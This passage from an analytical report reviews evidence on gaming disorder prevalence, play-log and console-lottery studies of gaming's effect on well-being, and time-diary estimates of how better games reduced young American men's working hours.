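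These three measures fit together. Next year's prevalence consists of the people who keep the disorder plus the people who newly develop it:

P<sub>t+1</sub> = P<sub>t</sub> × persistence + (1 − P<sub>t</sub>) × incidence

For 2023 to 2024, this gives 6.5% × 0.227 + 93.5% × 0.026, or about 1.5% + 2.4% = 3.9%, which matches the survey. So roughly three in five adolescents who had the disorder in 2024 did not have it a year earlier. The group stays a similar size partly because new people replace those who leave it.

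The persistence figures are much less certain than the others. The study contains 3,354 pairs of consecutive surveys, or about 670 for each interval, and only a few percent of those adolescents had the disorder at the start of the interval. Each persistence rate therefore depends on roughly 20 to 45 people. With so few people, the fall from 36.2% to 22.7% could easily be due to chance.

Busch and colleagues also found that the odds of developing the disorder were 1.78 times as high for boys as for girls. Because new cases were rare, this means boys were nearly 80% more likely to develop it. Among those who already had the disorder, it was not significantly more likely to persist in boys than in girls. Longer gaming time and higher perceived stress predicted both new cases and persistence. The result for stress is weaker than it looks, because the stress scale has only four items and the answers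 to them were not very consistent with each other.

In the Swiss survey by de Ternay and colleagues, weekly gaming time was fairly loosely associated with gaming disorder. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of weekly gaming time was associated with odds of having the disorder that were 1.89 times as high by the ICD-11 definition and 2.30 times as high by the DSM-5 definition. If the survey used natural logarithms, one unit means playing about 2.7 times as long. The association also partly reflects the disorder's effect on playing time, because people who lose control over gaming play more.

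### Circumstances, hours and game design

Prevalence in Germany rose and fell within a few years, too fast for a change in adolescents' basic makeup to explain it. Among girls, it rose from 1.7% to 3.4% in the first year of the pandemic and reached 6.1% in 2022, the same as among boys. Busch and colleagues suggest reasons for the rise including isolation, stress, a lack of other activities and parents who relaxed their rules while school was online. If they are right, the same adolescents might have had no disorder in an ordinary year.

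The timing complicates this explanation. DAK-Gesundheit, the health insurer that funds the panel, publishes its own results. The latest report, *Fortnite, TikTok & ChatGPT* (Paschke, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026), gives different figures for some years than the other analysis, even though three researchers worked on both.

| Survey year | Prevalence, Busch and colleagues | Prevalence, Paschke and colleagues | Average daily gaming time |
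|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 112 minutes |
| 2022 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 134 minutes |
| 2023 | 6.5% | 4.3% | 118 minutes |
| 2024 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 124 minutes |
| 2025 | Not covered | 4.5% | 103 minutes |

The times combine school days and weekends from the insurer's data and include only adolescents who played at least once a week. Busch and colleagues filled in missing answers statistically, but they report that leaving out incomplete answers gave similar results, so the filled-in answers don't obviously explain the gap in 2023.

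In both series, prevalence peaked well after gaming time did. Average gaming time was highest in April 2020, at about 153 minutes a day, when the insurer's researchers ran an extra survey of families who had already taken part. The definition may cause some of the delay, since it normally requires a year of problems, and grades and friendships also take time to suffer. But average hours are a poor guide to prevalence. In 2025 gaming time was the lowest in the series, yet prevalence rose from 3.4% to 4.5%. That rise could be due to chance in samples of about 1,000, as could the difference between 2019 and 2024 in Busch and colleagues' figures, but the rise to the peak is too large to attribute to chance.

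Every adolescent in Germany went through the pandemic at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Games also changed in those years, and Busch and colleagues mention better personalization and more immersive technology as possible causes of the increase. This is the explanation closest to engagement capture. But if better personalization had caused most of the rise, we would expect prevalence to keep climbing as the technology improved, and instead it fell. Design may have had a smaller effect than the pandemic, but these data can't separate the two.

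More direct evidence on design comes from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents*, Geudens, Bradt and colleagues (2026) followed secondary school students who played games, surveying them in three consecutive school years. The surveys covered gambling-like features, such as loot boxes (virtual packages with random contents) and wheels that players spin for prizes. Students who used these features more at the start had slightly worse symptoms a year later than students who had started with similar symptoms (a standardized effect of 0.10), but the effect had disappeared after two years. Neither spending on games nor having more hobbies independently predicted a change in symptoms. Students chose how much they used these features, so the one-year result doesn't prove that design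 caused the symptoms.

### How often the disorder passes

The German persistence rates fall in the middle of a wide range. In *The temporal stability of problematic gaming and gaming disorder*, Sun, Ho and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 longitudinal studies, mostly of adolescents, and estimated that 43–45% of people over the threshold were still over it after one year and 34–38% after two. Wartberg, Kriston and colleagues (2019) found persistence at the low end, 14.4% over a year, in the German families they surveyed for *A longitudinal study on psychosocial causes and consequences of internet gaming disorder*. Results from individual studies vary even more, and *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* lists two-year rates from under 1% to 84%.

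Some persistence rates look low because they are shares of the whole sample, not just of the people who began with the disorder. *Individual and Interpersonal Factors Associated with the Incidence, Persistence, and Remission* (Marrero, Fumero and colleagues, 2021) reports a persistence rate of 2.7% and a remission rate of 4.2% for Spanish adolescents over nine months. These must be shares of the whole sample, because otherwise they would add up to 100%. Among those who began with the disorder, persistence was 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or about 39%, close to the pooled estimate.

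Even with a consistent definition, surveys make recovery look more common than it is. An adolescent who scores 10 for symptoms on the German questionnaire is one point over the cutoff. If she answers one question slightly less emphatically the next year, she scores 9 and counts as recovered, though nothing in her life has changed. People just below the cutoff can just as easily move above it and count as new cases.

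A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 adolescents have the disorder and that nobody develops it or recovers during the year. Suppose also that the questionnaire detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, and that its errors in one year are unrelated to those in the next.

| | Flagged in year one | Flagged in both years |
|---|---|---|
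| 30 with the disorder | 24 | 19.2 |
| 970 without it | 19.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 43.4 | 19.6 |

Although nobody's condition changed, only 19.6 of the 43.4 people flagged in year one are flagged again in year two, an apparent persistence of 45%. Another 23.8 people are flagged for the first time in year two, an apparent incidence of 2.5%. Both figures are similar to those in published studies.

An error rate of 2% is plausible. When Chew and colleagues asked how many hours people played on a given day, 2.1% of the answers were over 24. Some errors would repeat, though, because a person who misunderstands a question once may well misunderstand it again, so the distortion would be smaller than in the example.

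How often problematic gaming seems to pass also depends on how strict the cutoff is. In the Flemish study, between 1.5% and 1.9% of students met the cutoff each year. Of the 344 who answered in all three years, 14 met it at least once, three met it twice, and none met it every time. Symptoms were more persistent than these counts suggest. Students' symptom scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.60 between years, so those who scored high one year tended to score fairly high the next. *A longitudinal study of the individual‐ and group‐level problematic gaming* found a similar correlation, 0.56, among Swedish adolescents, but it used a much broader definition. Under that definition, 24% of them counted as problematic gamers, and 46% of those still did at the second survey.

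These results are compatible because a stricter definition produces more apparent recovery, even when people's symptoms are equally stable. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.55 between surveys, about half of the people in the top 24% will be there again in the next survey, compared with less than a quarter of those in the top 3%.

But measurement error can't explain all of the apparent recovery. In Sun and colleagues' estimates, about 44% of people with gaming disorder are still classified as having it after one year, and about 36% after two. If nobody truly changed and errors were unrelated from year to year, the two figures would be the same. If 56% of affected people truly recovered every year and none relapsed, only about 19% would remain after two years. Most likely, some people were never really ill, some recover quickly, and a smaller group stays ill or relapses. The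 sizes of these groups are unknown because the one-year and two-year estimates come from partly different studies.

Dropout can also make recovery look more common than it is. Geudens and colleagues warn that students with worse symptoms may have been more likely to leave the study, which would hide some persistent cases. As for whether the harm is hard to reverse, the surveys suggest that it often passes in adolescents, though less often than the raw figures imply. They don't show whether it would pass as often if the product kept getting better at holding people's attention.

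### Does the diagnosis describe an illness?

Some researchers think these surveys count the wrong thing, partly because the criteria treat ordinary enthusiasm as a disease. Someone who loves a game will think about it at work and play it to cheer up, just as a keen runner thinks about running. Survey answers can also suggest addiction where there may be none. In *On the Prevalence of Addicted or Problematic Gaming in Finland*, 13 people said that games were a problem for them "almost always". Eight of them reported their weekly hours, which were 72, 30, 10, 7, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Playing for an hour a week may trouble someone for good reasons, but it is hard to call that addiction.

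Nagata and colleagues answer that a diagnosis also requires distress or impairment, so a happy player with a demanding hobby shouldn't receive one. *Structure and stability of internet gaming disorder from childhood to late adolescence*, which assessed a group of children five times between the ages of 10 and 18, supports this distinction between enthusiasm and harm. Signs of heavy involvement in gaming dropped sharply at 18, but negative consequences did not. However, increases in heavy involvement predicted more negative consequences at 14 and 18.

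This answer works better for the manuals than for many surveys. On the German questionnaire, an adolescent meets the cutoff for consequences if their average answer is barely more than one step above "strongly disagree." The questionnaire also requires that problems be lasting or almost daily, which makes it stricter, but it still relies on adolescents' own reports. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that clinical interviews might give different results.

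Another objection is that excessive gaming is mostly a symptom of something else, usually depression. De Ternay and colleagues cite a study in which 62.3% of people who met the DSM-5 threshold also met the criteria for depression. In their own survey, men who screened positive for depression had 4.4 times the odds of gaming disorder by the ICD-11 definition and 2.4 times the odds by the DSM-5, after adjustment for anxiety and gaming time. The ICD-11 definition, though stricter, therefore doesn't exclude people who are depressed. Anxiety was associated with the disorder only under the DSM-5, perhaps because criteria such as playing to escape a bad mood partly measure general distress.

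Longitudinal studies give this objection some support. *Psychopathology and gaming disorder in adolescents* (Falcione and Weber, 2025) followed 4,289 American adolescents over three yearly waves, and Busch and colleagues cite it as evidence that psychological problems predict later symptoms of gaming disorder. But they also cite research in which gaming disorder made some young people's mental health worse. *Negative Consequences Experienced by Individuals with Gaming Disorder Symptoms* (Düll, Müller and Steins-Loeber, 2024) found 48 longitudinal studies of what follows the symptoms. However, a third factor, such as conflict at home, could cause both the gaming and the later distress.

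Nagata and colleagues reply that many psychiatric conditions occur together and that a bad way of coping can grow into a disorder of its own. A disorder can also be real even if it often passes. Sun and colleagues found that problematic gaming persists about as often as gambling disorder, though less often than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. These replies show convincingly that some people's gaming does serious damage, but not that this is true of everyone who scores above a survey's cutoff.

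For engagement capture, whether the game adds to the harm matters more than whether gaming disorder is a separate diagnosis. A depressed teenager who stays up playing until three in the morning may be worse off than if he had gone to bed, or he might have lain awake until three anyway. Symptom surveys can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure what he would have done without the game.

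Cutoffs can also miss people who are worried about their own gaming. In the last year of the Flemish study, 61 students said they had sought help for gaming problems, and 55 of them scored below the threshold. Some may have recovered with that help, but none of the 61 had been over the threshold in the two earlier surveys.

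## Play logs and a console lottery: do more hours lower well-being?

The surveys count people whose gaming is already a problem. They don't show whether an extra hour of play makes an ordinary player worse off. Two kinds of evidence come closer to answering that question. Several research teams have obtained play logs, which automatically record what a person played, when and for how long, and compared them with how the players said they felt. In Japan, shops held lotteries to decide who could buy a scarce new console, so researchers could compare winners with losers.

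Neither kind of evidence shows that more play lowers well-being on average, and the Japanese lottery winners felt better. But a few people could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is near zero, so we also need to estimate how many such people these studies could have missed.

### Why people's own estimates mislead

Most research on gaming relies on players' own estimates of how many hours they play, and people estimate this poorly. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, cite two comparisons of reported hours with play logs. Players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* reported only about 30 more minutes for each additional hour logged. In the online game *EverQuest II*, the correlation between reported and logged hours was just 0.37.

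If these errors were random, they would shrink any true correlation between hours and well-being to about a third of its size, given the correlation of 0.37 between reported and true hours. But some errors probably depend on mood. Someone who feels low may judge their gaming harshly and report more of it, and Ballou and colleagues mention findings that people who are more depressed overestimate their smartphone use. So when the same person reports both hours and mood, the two can be correlated even if playing has no effect on mood.

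Logs avoid this problem but have others. They count a console left running as play, and one company's logs omit play on other companies' devices. They also need a lot of cleaning. To build the dataset described in *Open Play*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues merged or deleted 87% of the raw Xbox records, most of them under five minutes long.

### Seven games, then a whole console

The largest of these studies is *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022). The team persuaded seven publishers to email the players of one game each and share the play logs of those who agreed. The games ranged from *Animal Crossing* to the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. The team surveyed the final sample of 38,935 active players up to three times, two weeks apart.

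Heavy and light players differ in many ways besides their hours, so the analysis compared each player with their own usual level. In simplified form, the model is

w<sub>t</sub> = α w<sub>t−1</sub> + β h<sub>t−1</sub> + error

Here w and h are how far a player's well-being and average daily hours are above or below that player's norm. The number of interest, β, is the change in well-being over the next two weeks after someone plays an hour a day more than usual.

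The estimated effect of more play on well-being was close to zero. Feelings improved by 0.03 points on a 13-point scale from negative to positive (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16), and life satisfaction fell by 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (−0.15 to 0.09). Well-being didn't predict later hours either. Vuorre and colleagues estimate that people notice a change in their feelings only when it reaches about 0.26 points, so an average player would have to add roughly ten hours a day to feel any different.

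Comparing players with themselves over time removes fixed differences such as personality, but not circumstances that change. A week off work gives someone more time to play and may also improve their mood, which could hide a harmful effect of playing. The logs also covered only one game per person, so a player who switched to another game would appear to have played less.

The short time span is a bigger problem for detecting a slow harm, because six weeks of data can't show whether small effects build up. Vuorre and colleagues calculate that if an effect of this size kept building up, players would notice it only after 17 weeks. They offer this as reassurance and consider such a buildup unrealistic, but 17 weeks is a short time for someone who plays for years.

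People's reasons for playing predicted their well-being better than their hours did. When players felt more than usual that they were playing because they wanted to, their life satisfaction was higher two weeks later, by 0.18 points for each point on a seven-point scale. Feeling pressured to play was associated with lower life satisfaction, by 0.11 points, but the uncertainty interval included zero. The distinction between wanting to play and feeling pressured to play is closer to engagement capture than hours played, because capture concerns time that people would rather not have spent.

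Ballou and colleagues' 2025 study covered a whole console instead of a single game. Nintendo supplied logs showing how long 703 American adults had played its own games on the Switch, and the players completed one survey. Hours played over the previous two weeks did not predict life satisfaction, current mood, depressive symptoms or general mental well-being, and neither did hours over any other period, from the last hour to the last year.

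These results do not show that the effect of playtime is negligible. To show that, researchers can use an equivalence test, which requires the whole range of plausible effects to lie within limits set in advance. Here the limit was 0.06 points on a five-point scale for each extra daily hour of play. The reasoning was that people notice a change of about 0.3 points and American adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so a smaller hourly effect would not be noticeable even if they spent all of that time playing. For general well-being, the plausible range ran from −0.02 to 0.18, well past the limit. All the tests were inconclusive, and Ballou and colleagues say that they found no evidence of an effect, which does not show that there is none. One reason the tests were inconclusive is that participants played so little, with just over half having no logged session in the two weeks before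 the survey.

Players' own view of their gaming did predict well-being. They rated on a seven-point scale whether gaming interfered with or helped five parts of life, such as work, social life and daily routines. Each point higher went with about 0.24 points more well-being, however much the person played. The scale was new and untested, though, and one of its five items concerned managing emotions, which overlaps with well-being. Unhappy people may also blame games for unhappiness that has other causes.

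According to PsyPost, a study of Xbox players had a similar result. Its software checked every five minutes whether players were online, and six surveys over about three months found no significant link between play time and well-being.

### Late nights and sleep

The newest log studies use the Open Play data, which cover British and American players, nearly all aged 18 to 40, over 12 weeks. The logs come from the Nintendo Switch, Xbox and Steam, a large store for computer games. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2025) set out their hypotheses for *Psychological Wellbeing, Sleep, and Video Gaming* in advance, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked.

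Sleep loss is an obvious way gaming could do harm, since evening play can easily run past bedtime. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026), a draft report on 1,578 players, examined play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each additional 10 minutes of late-night play a day was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher probability of reporting fairly bad or very bad sleep, or about five points for an additional hour.

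Földes found no meaningful change in sleep duration, daytime sleepiness or well-being with more late-night play. The equivalence tests in this study were conclusive. An effect counted as negligible if 36 more minutes of late-night play a day (one standard deviation, or SD) changed the outcome by less than 0.1 SD. For sleep duration, this rules out a change of more than about seven minutes a night, so players who stayed up late mostly seem to have shifted their sleep later without shortening it much.

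It is unclear whether the games caused the worse sleep quality. American participants also kept a daily diary for a month, and those who often played late reported worse sleep than those who rarely did. But people did not report worse sleep on nights when they played later than usual for them. If late play directly disturbed sleep, we would expect worse sleep on those nights. Late-night players may have other habits that harm their sleep, or people who sleep badly may play late because they are awake anyway.

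### Good sessions barely predict more play

A second Open Play report tests whether players come back because they enjoyed themselves, as people in the industry often assume. In *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues asked 555 American players every day for a month how satisfying their latest session had been. They defined satisfaction by three psychological needs: feeling free to choose, competent and connected to others. Then they checked the logs to see whether the person played in the next 24 hours.

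People played after about 52% of surveys. When a session was one point more satisfying than usual on a seven-point scale, the chance of playing again rose by about one percentage point, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of three percentage points. Frustration in the rest of life didn't lead to more play either, though we might expect it to if people mainly used games to escape a bad day.

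The same report analyzed about 102,000 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning dirty objects, whose 8,969 players rated their experience while playing. A rise from the lowest possible satisfaction to the highest was associated with returning to the game 3.7 hours sooner and with sessions about six minutes longer, though the increase in session length could easily be due to chance. But players' ratings usually varied by less than one point on the ten-point scale, so a typical good session was only about half a minute longer.

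Treating hours as a sign of value assumes that people choose to play more when their earlier play was good for them. In these data, that link is very weak from one day to the next. Ballou and colleagues suggest that habit, past rewards and circumstances may matter more. Someone may play at nine every evening because the children are asleep by then, whether or not yesterday's session was any good. If so, a system rewarded for minutes of play could gain more by strengthening habits and cues than by making its worlds more satisfying.

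Satisfaction might still determine which games people keep playing for months, and the three questions about it measured it imprecisely, which would make any link look weaker. In Activision's matchmaking test, retention and self-reported fun seemed to move together. That test compared two versions of a game across many players, while the motivation report compared one player's better and worse days, so both results could be right. If hours are only weakly related to satisfaction, critics of gaming can't treat a rise in hours as good evidence of misery, any more than others can treat it as good evidence of enjoyment.

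The players also said what they would probably have done instead of playing. In about 40% of 14,041 answers, they named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work or seeing people. On those days, they rated how well their needs were met in life only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence that the lost activities mattered little, because people may not know what they would otherwise have done.

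### The Japanese console lotteries

In all of these studies, people chose their own hours of play. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem, but researchers can hardly assign people to years of gaming. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a natural experiment, a situation in which chance assigns people to groups. During the pandemic, the Nintendo Switch and the PlayStation 5 (PS5) were so scarce that Japanese retailers held lotteries for the right to buy one. Everyone who entered wanted a console, and luck largely decided who got one.

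The team surveyed people aged 10 to 69 in five rounds between December 2020 and March 2022. Of 97,602 responses, 8,192 came from lottery entrants. The Switch lottery accounted for 1,773 of these, of whom 52% had won, and the PS5 lottery for 6,419, of whom 22% had won. Some people answered in more than one round. The survey measured psychological distress with six questions about the previous month and life satisfaction with five.

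PS5 winners played about half an hour a day more than losers (0.53 hours), with no increase in smartphone gaming. Winners also felt better. To estimate the effect of an hour of play, we can divide the difference in well-being by the difference in hours:

effect of one hour ≈ (winners' well-being − losers' well-being) / (winners' hours − losers' hours)

For life satisfaction this gives 0.15 / 0.53, or about 0.28 SD, close to the published figure of 0.27. Dividing by the difference in ownership instead gives the effect of owning a console. The table shows the study's estimates.

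| | Reduction in distress | Gain in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a Switch lottery | 0.18 SD | Not given |
| Owning a Switch as a result | 0.60 SD | Not given |
| Winning a PS5 lottery | 0.08 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Owning a PS5 as a result | 0.12 SD | 0.23 SD |
| One more hour of play a day | 0.20 SD | 0.27 SD |

The figure for the Switch looks large partly because many entrants who lost the lottery had a Switch anyway. Winning raised ownership by only about 30 percentage points, so the calculation attributes the whole difference between winners and losers to the less than a third of winners who had a Switch only because they won.

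The 0.20 SD gain in mental health (95% interval 0.01 to 0.40) for each extra daily hour of play is much less certain than the effect of winning. It also depends on the assumption that winning affected people only through their own hours of play. But winning a coveted prize is pleasant in itself, and a Switch may please a parent because it keeps the children happy. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for ownership are more trustworthy than those for hours, which also depend on self-reported play.

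The lottery was not perfectly random, because people who entered more often were more likely to win and shops offered different odds. The team adjusted for the number of entries. They also found no significant difference in well-being between future winners and losers before the lotteries, which makes it unlikely that happier people won more often.

The results also show that ordinary comparisons can mislead. Egami and colleagues first compared people without using the lottery, adjusting for age, work and other characteristics. In two of five such comparisons, gaming was associated with slightly more distress, whereas the lottery suggests that gaming reduced distress.

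Gains were smaller when play exceeded three hours a day, but the study doesn't show that longer play made people worse off. Adolescents gained more than adults from a Switch but less from a PS5. Egami and colleagues suggest this may be because people more often play the PS5 alone and families may argue about it.

The pandemic probably made the benefits of playing larger. People were distressed, and those who were most distressed gained the most. People also had fewer alternatives, so playing displaced less of other activities, such as exercise at the gym. Egami and colleagues say their estimates may be higher than they would be in normal times, and that they can't say what happens when someone who rarely plays suddenly starts playing for very long hours.

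An extra hour helped in Japan but did almost nothing in the logs. Apart from the pandemic, one reason is that the two kinds of study looked at different kinds of hours. An adult who already owns a console can play as much as they like, and if they choose sensibly, they will stop when another hour is worth no more than whatever else they could do, so the effect of one more hour should be close to zero. Lottery winners gained access to a console they had wanted and could not get. Neither kind of study measured the effect of an extra hour that a system obtained by making it harder to stop.

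### How an average can hide a minority

The surveys of gaming disorder suggest that roughly 2–4% of people in the general population have the disorder, while the log studies find almost no effect of hours. These results may seem to conflict, but a simple calculation shows that they need not. An average effect is the effect on each group weighted by its share of the population:

average effect = p × (effect on the vulnerable) + (1 − p) × (effect on everyone else)

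If 36 more minutes of late-night play a day lowered well-being by one SD in 3% of players and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.03 SD, well within the ±0.1 SD that Földes treats as negligible. For the affected players, the loss would be serious, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the bottom sixth.

| Who is affected | Effect on each of them | Effect on everyone else | Average |
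|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of players | −1 SD | None | −0.03 SD |
| 3% of players | −1 SD | +0.03 SD | About zero |
| 10% of players | −1 SD | None | −0.10 SD |
| All players | −0.03 SD | – | −0.03 SD |

Földes's estimate was more precise than this test required. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.03 SD to a gain of about 0.02 SD for the same 36 minutes, so the example in the first row is right at the edge of that interval. But if the other 97% each gained 0.03 SD, perhaps from a relaxing evening, the average would be almost zero.

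The larger study by Vuorre and colleagues is consistent with even greater harm to a small group of players. At the lower end of their interval, an extra daily hour of play reduces average life satisfaction by 0.15 points. If that entire loss fell on 3% of players, each of them would drop five points on a ten-point scale.

Looking directly for very unhappy players would not help much. If well-being follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of people are more than two SDs below the average. If 3% of players lost a full SD of well-being, that share would rise to 2.7%. A sample the size of Földes's would then have about 42 very unhappy people instead of 36, a difference chance could easily produce.

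The log studies can't rule out the hidden harm, but they don't show that it exists, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. The German surveys found that longer gaming time predicted new cases of disorder, but hours are only a rough indicator of problem gaming. Karl Landsteiner University (2026) reports that teenagers with symptoms of internet gaming disorder did worse on every cognitive ability tested, but that after accounting for symptoms, longer hours were associated with slightly better results on some of them. Loss of control over gaming seems to matter more than the number of hours, and most log studies didn't separate players who had lost control from those who hadn't.

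If each additional hour made nearly everyone noticeably less happy within weeks, Vuorre and colleagues would very probably have seen it in the averages. Large, widespread short-term harm therefore looks unlikely for adults who play ordinary games.

### Who is missing from the samples

The log studies and the surveys of gaming disorder mostly cover different age groups. Every log study described here recruited adults, while many of the surveys followed adolescents, who have less control over their schedules and may have less self-control. Of the studies of playing time, only the Japanese one included anyone under 18, and its youngest participants were 10.

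The heaviest players are also rare in these data. Only 2.6% of the play records in Vuorre and colleagues' study exceeded three hours a day in the game concerned. Researchers also delete very long sessions, because a 12-hour session usually means a faulty record or a console left on. The cutoff was 10 hours in Vuorre and colleagues' study and eight in the motivation report. This is sensible, but a few of the deleted records may belong to the people whose gaming is most out of control.

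The people who volunteer for these studies may not be typical players. Game publishers emailed players on behalf of Vuorre and colleagues, and between 0.1% and 3% took part. Those who later dropped out were less satisfied with their lives and felt more pressured to play, though they also played less. When the team tested different assumptions about how the dropouts felt, the small effect of hours on mood changed from positive to negative. In Open Play, 34,922 people took the screening survey, but fewer than 2,000 linked a gaming account and completed at least one later survey. Weighting the sample to match the population's age, gender and ethnicity would not solve this, because Ballou found in *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* that demographic characteristics explained at most 5.4% of the variation in how people in the dataset played.

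The data also leave out many games. Nintendo shared data only on games it publishes, which made up 63% of Switch play, and Open Play has no PlayStation logs. Its phone data come from screenshots by fewer than 200 people, and neither the sleep report nor the motivation report used them. Phone games are an obvious place to look for harm from engagement optimization, because people keep their phones within reach, even in bed, and many of these games are free and earn money only if people keep playing.

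Researchers could use existing data to check whether extra hours go with lower well-being among people who have symptoms of gaming disorder. Open Play measured those symptoms near the beginning and end of its surveys, and its records are public. The group would be small, since 3% of the sleep report's sample is only about 47 people. A better study would recruit several hundred players who say they have trouble stopping and follow their logs for a year or more.

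## Time diaries: what better games displaced, and their effect on young men's work

Play logs record how long people play, but not what they gave up to do it, so this section uses time diaries, which cover the whole day. Since 2003, interviewers for the American Time Use Survey have phoned a sample of people aged 15 and over and asked them to go through the previous day, activity by activity. Each person describes only one day, so the diaries can't show how an individual's habits change, but averages over thousands of people show how a group's use of time has changed.

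Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, used these diaries to estimate that improvements in games and other recreational computing had cut the working hours of American men aged 21 to 30 by about 2% in a decade. Their method can estimate how much time improved entertainment draws from other activities, but it can't detect engagement capture because it assumes that people gain from whatever they choose to spend more time on.

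### Where the extra hours came from

The table gives average hours per week for men aged 21 to 30, from the *Online Appendix for “Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men”* (2021). Recreational computing includes games, social media, browsing and leisure time on smartphones. Sleep, eating and personal care count as leisure only beyond the first seven hours a day.

| | 2004–07 | 2014–17 | Change |
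|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.5 | 36.7 | −1.7 |
| All leisure | 61.0 | 63.3 | +2.3 |
| Recreational computing | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 |
| Games alone | 2.0 | 3.8 | +1.8 |
| Sleep, eating and personal care | 24.3 | 25.9 | +1.6 |
| Television and films | 17.3 | 15.6 | −1.7 |
| Socializing | 7.8 | 7.7 | −0.1 |
| Other leisure | 8.3 | 8.2 | −0.1 |

Within leisure, television lost the most time. This is roughly what defenders of gaming would predict, and replacing television with games seems to do little harm. The estimated change in socializing was small, but it is imprecise enough to allow a fall of almost an hour a week. It also excludes time spent talking with friends while playing online, which the diaries record as computing. Sleep rose, which is consistent with the play-log finding that late-night gaming barely shortened it, though the rise may partly come from how the survey records sleep.

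The two columns describe almost entirely different men, since nearly everyone aged 21 to 30 in 2005 was over 30 by 2015, so the table doesn't show anyone giving up television for games. Aguiar and colleagues looked for direct competition between the two and didn't find it. Groups of young men who spent more time on computing also spent slightly more of their remaining leisure on television. On days with major sports broadcasts, Americans watched about 11 minutes more television than usual without cutting their computing time. Close day-to-day competition therefore seems unlikely, but young men who grew up with online games might still watch less television than earlier generations did.

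### A demand system for leisure

Young men had both more free time and better games in 2014–17, and either could have increased the time they spent playing. To separate these causes, Aguiar and colleagues borrowed a method economists use to study spending. When people get richer, their spending on restaurant meals grows proportionally more than their spending on salt. Similarly, people with more free time may expand some activities much more than others.

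The model starts with the enjoyment v that a person gets from all leisure activities. Leaving out individual differences in taste, it is

v = Σ<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>)<sup>1 − 1/η<sub>i</sub></sup> / (1 − 1/η<sub>i</sub>)

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the time spent on activity i, and θ<sub>i</sub> is the quality of that activity, which the paper calls its technology. The parameter η<sub>i</sub> describes how slowly the activity becomes less rewarding as the hours add up. If η<sub>i</sub> is high, the fifth hour is worth almost as much as the first.

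A person in this model moves time between activities until the last minute of each is worth the same. If the last minute of television were worth less than another minute of gaming, he would switch. This gives the time spent on each activity:

h<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub><sup>η<sub>i</sub> − 1</sup> × q<sup>−η<sub>i</sub></sup>

where q is the value of one more minute of leisure. When someone has more free time, q falls and every activity expands, but those with a high η expand the most. The percentage increase in an activity when total leisure rises by 1% is

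β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / η̄

where η̄ is the average of all the η's, weighted by how much time each activity takes up. The line showing how an activity grows with total leisure is its leisure Engel curve, named after the curves that relate household spending to income. An activity with a β above 1 is a leisure luxury.

Estimating β requires differences in free time that are unrelated to how much people like games. Aguiar and colleagues grouped 6,780 young men by education, region, industry and period, and compared groups whose leisure had changed by different amounts. The recession that began in 2007 hit some states and industries much harder than others. A builder who loses work has more free time, but presumably likes games no more than before.

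For young men, 1% more leisure went with about 2.5% more recreational computing, 1.2% more television, 0.8% more sleep, eating and personal care, and 0.5% more socializing. The increase in computing was smaller for older men and for women, between 1.4% and 1.8%. At the young men's 2014–17 averages, about 14 minutes of each additional hour of leisure would go to computing.

### More free time or better games

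The next step is to predict how much computing would have grown if its quality had stayed the same. Aguiar and colleagues use sleep, eating and personal care as a reference, because they assume that the quality of these activities has not changed. The growth in computing time then splits into two parts:

Δ ln h<sub>computing</sub> = (β<sub>computing</sub> / β<sub>sleep</sub>) × Δ ln h<sub>sleep</sub> + (η<sub>computing</sub> − 1) × Δ ln θ<sub>computing</sub>

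The first term on the right is the effect of more free time, and the last is the effect of better technology. Time in the reference activities rose by 6.7%, and computing time responds to extra leisure about 3.3 times as strongly, so more free time accounts for a rise of about 22% in computing time. Computing time rose by 60%, which leaves 38 percentage points for better technology.

These percentages are differences in logarithms, which can be added but understate large increases. In the main paper, which adjusts the sample to match the population's education levels, computing rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours, an ordinary percentage increase of more than 80%.

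The conclusion that computing became more attractive relative to other leisure does not depend on the equations. Young men's computing time grew by more than their total leisure, so they spent less time on all other leisure combined even though they had more free time. More free time alone could explain this only if people with more leisure wanted less of everything else, which is implausible and contradicts the estimates for each activity. However, computing could have become relatively more attractive for reasons other than better technology.

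The exact split is less certain. If the rise in recorded sleep comes from how the survey classifies activities, the calculation overstates the role of free time. When Aguiar and colleagues used all other leisure as the reference instead, the share they attributed to technology rose from 38% to 60%.

### From better games to shorter working hours

If leisure becomes more rewarding, an hour of work costs more in lost enjoyment. In the model, this has the same effect on work as a pay cut. With the paper's main assumptions, the change in working hours is

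Δ ln N = −J × (s / ε) × (η<sub>computing</sub> − 1) × Δ ln θ<sub>computing</sub>

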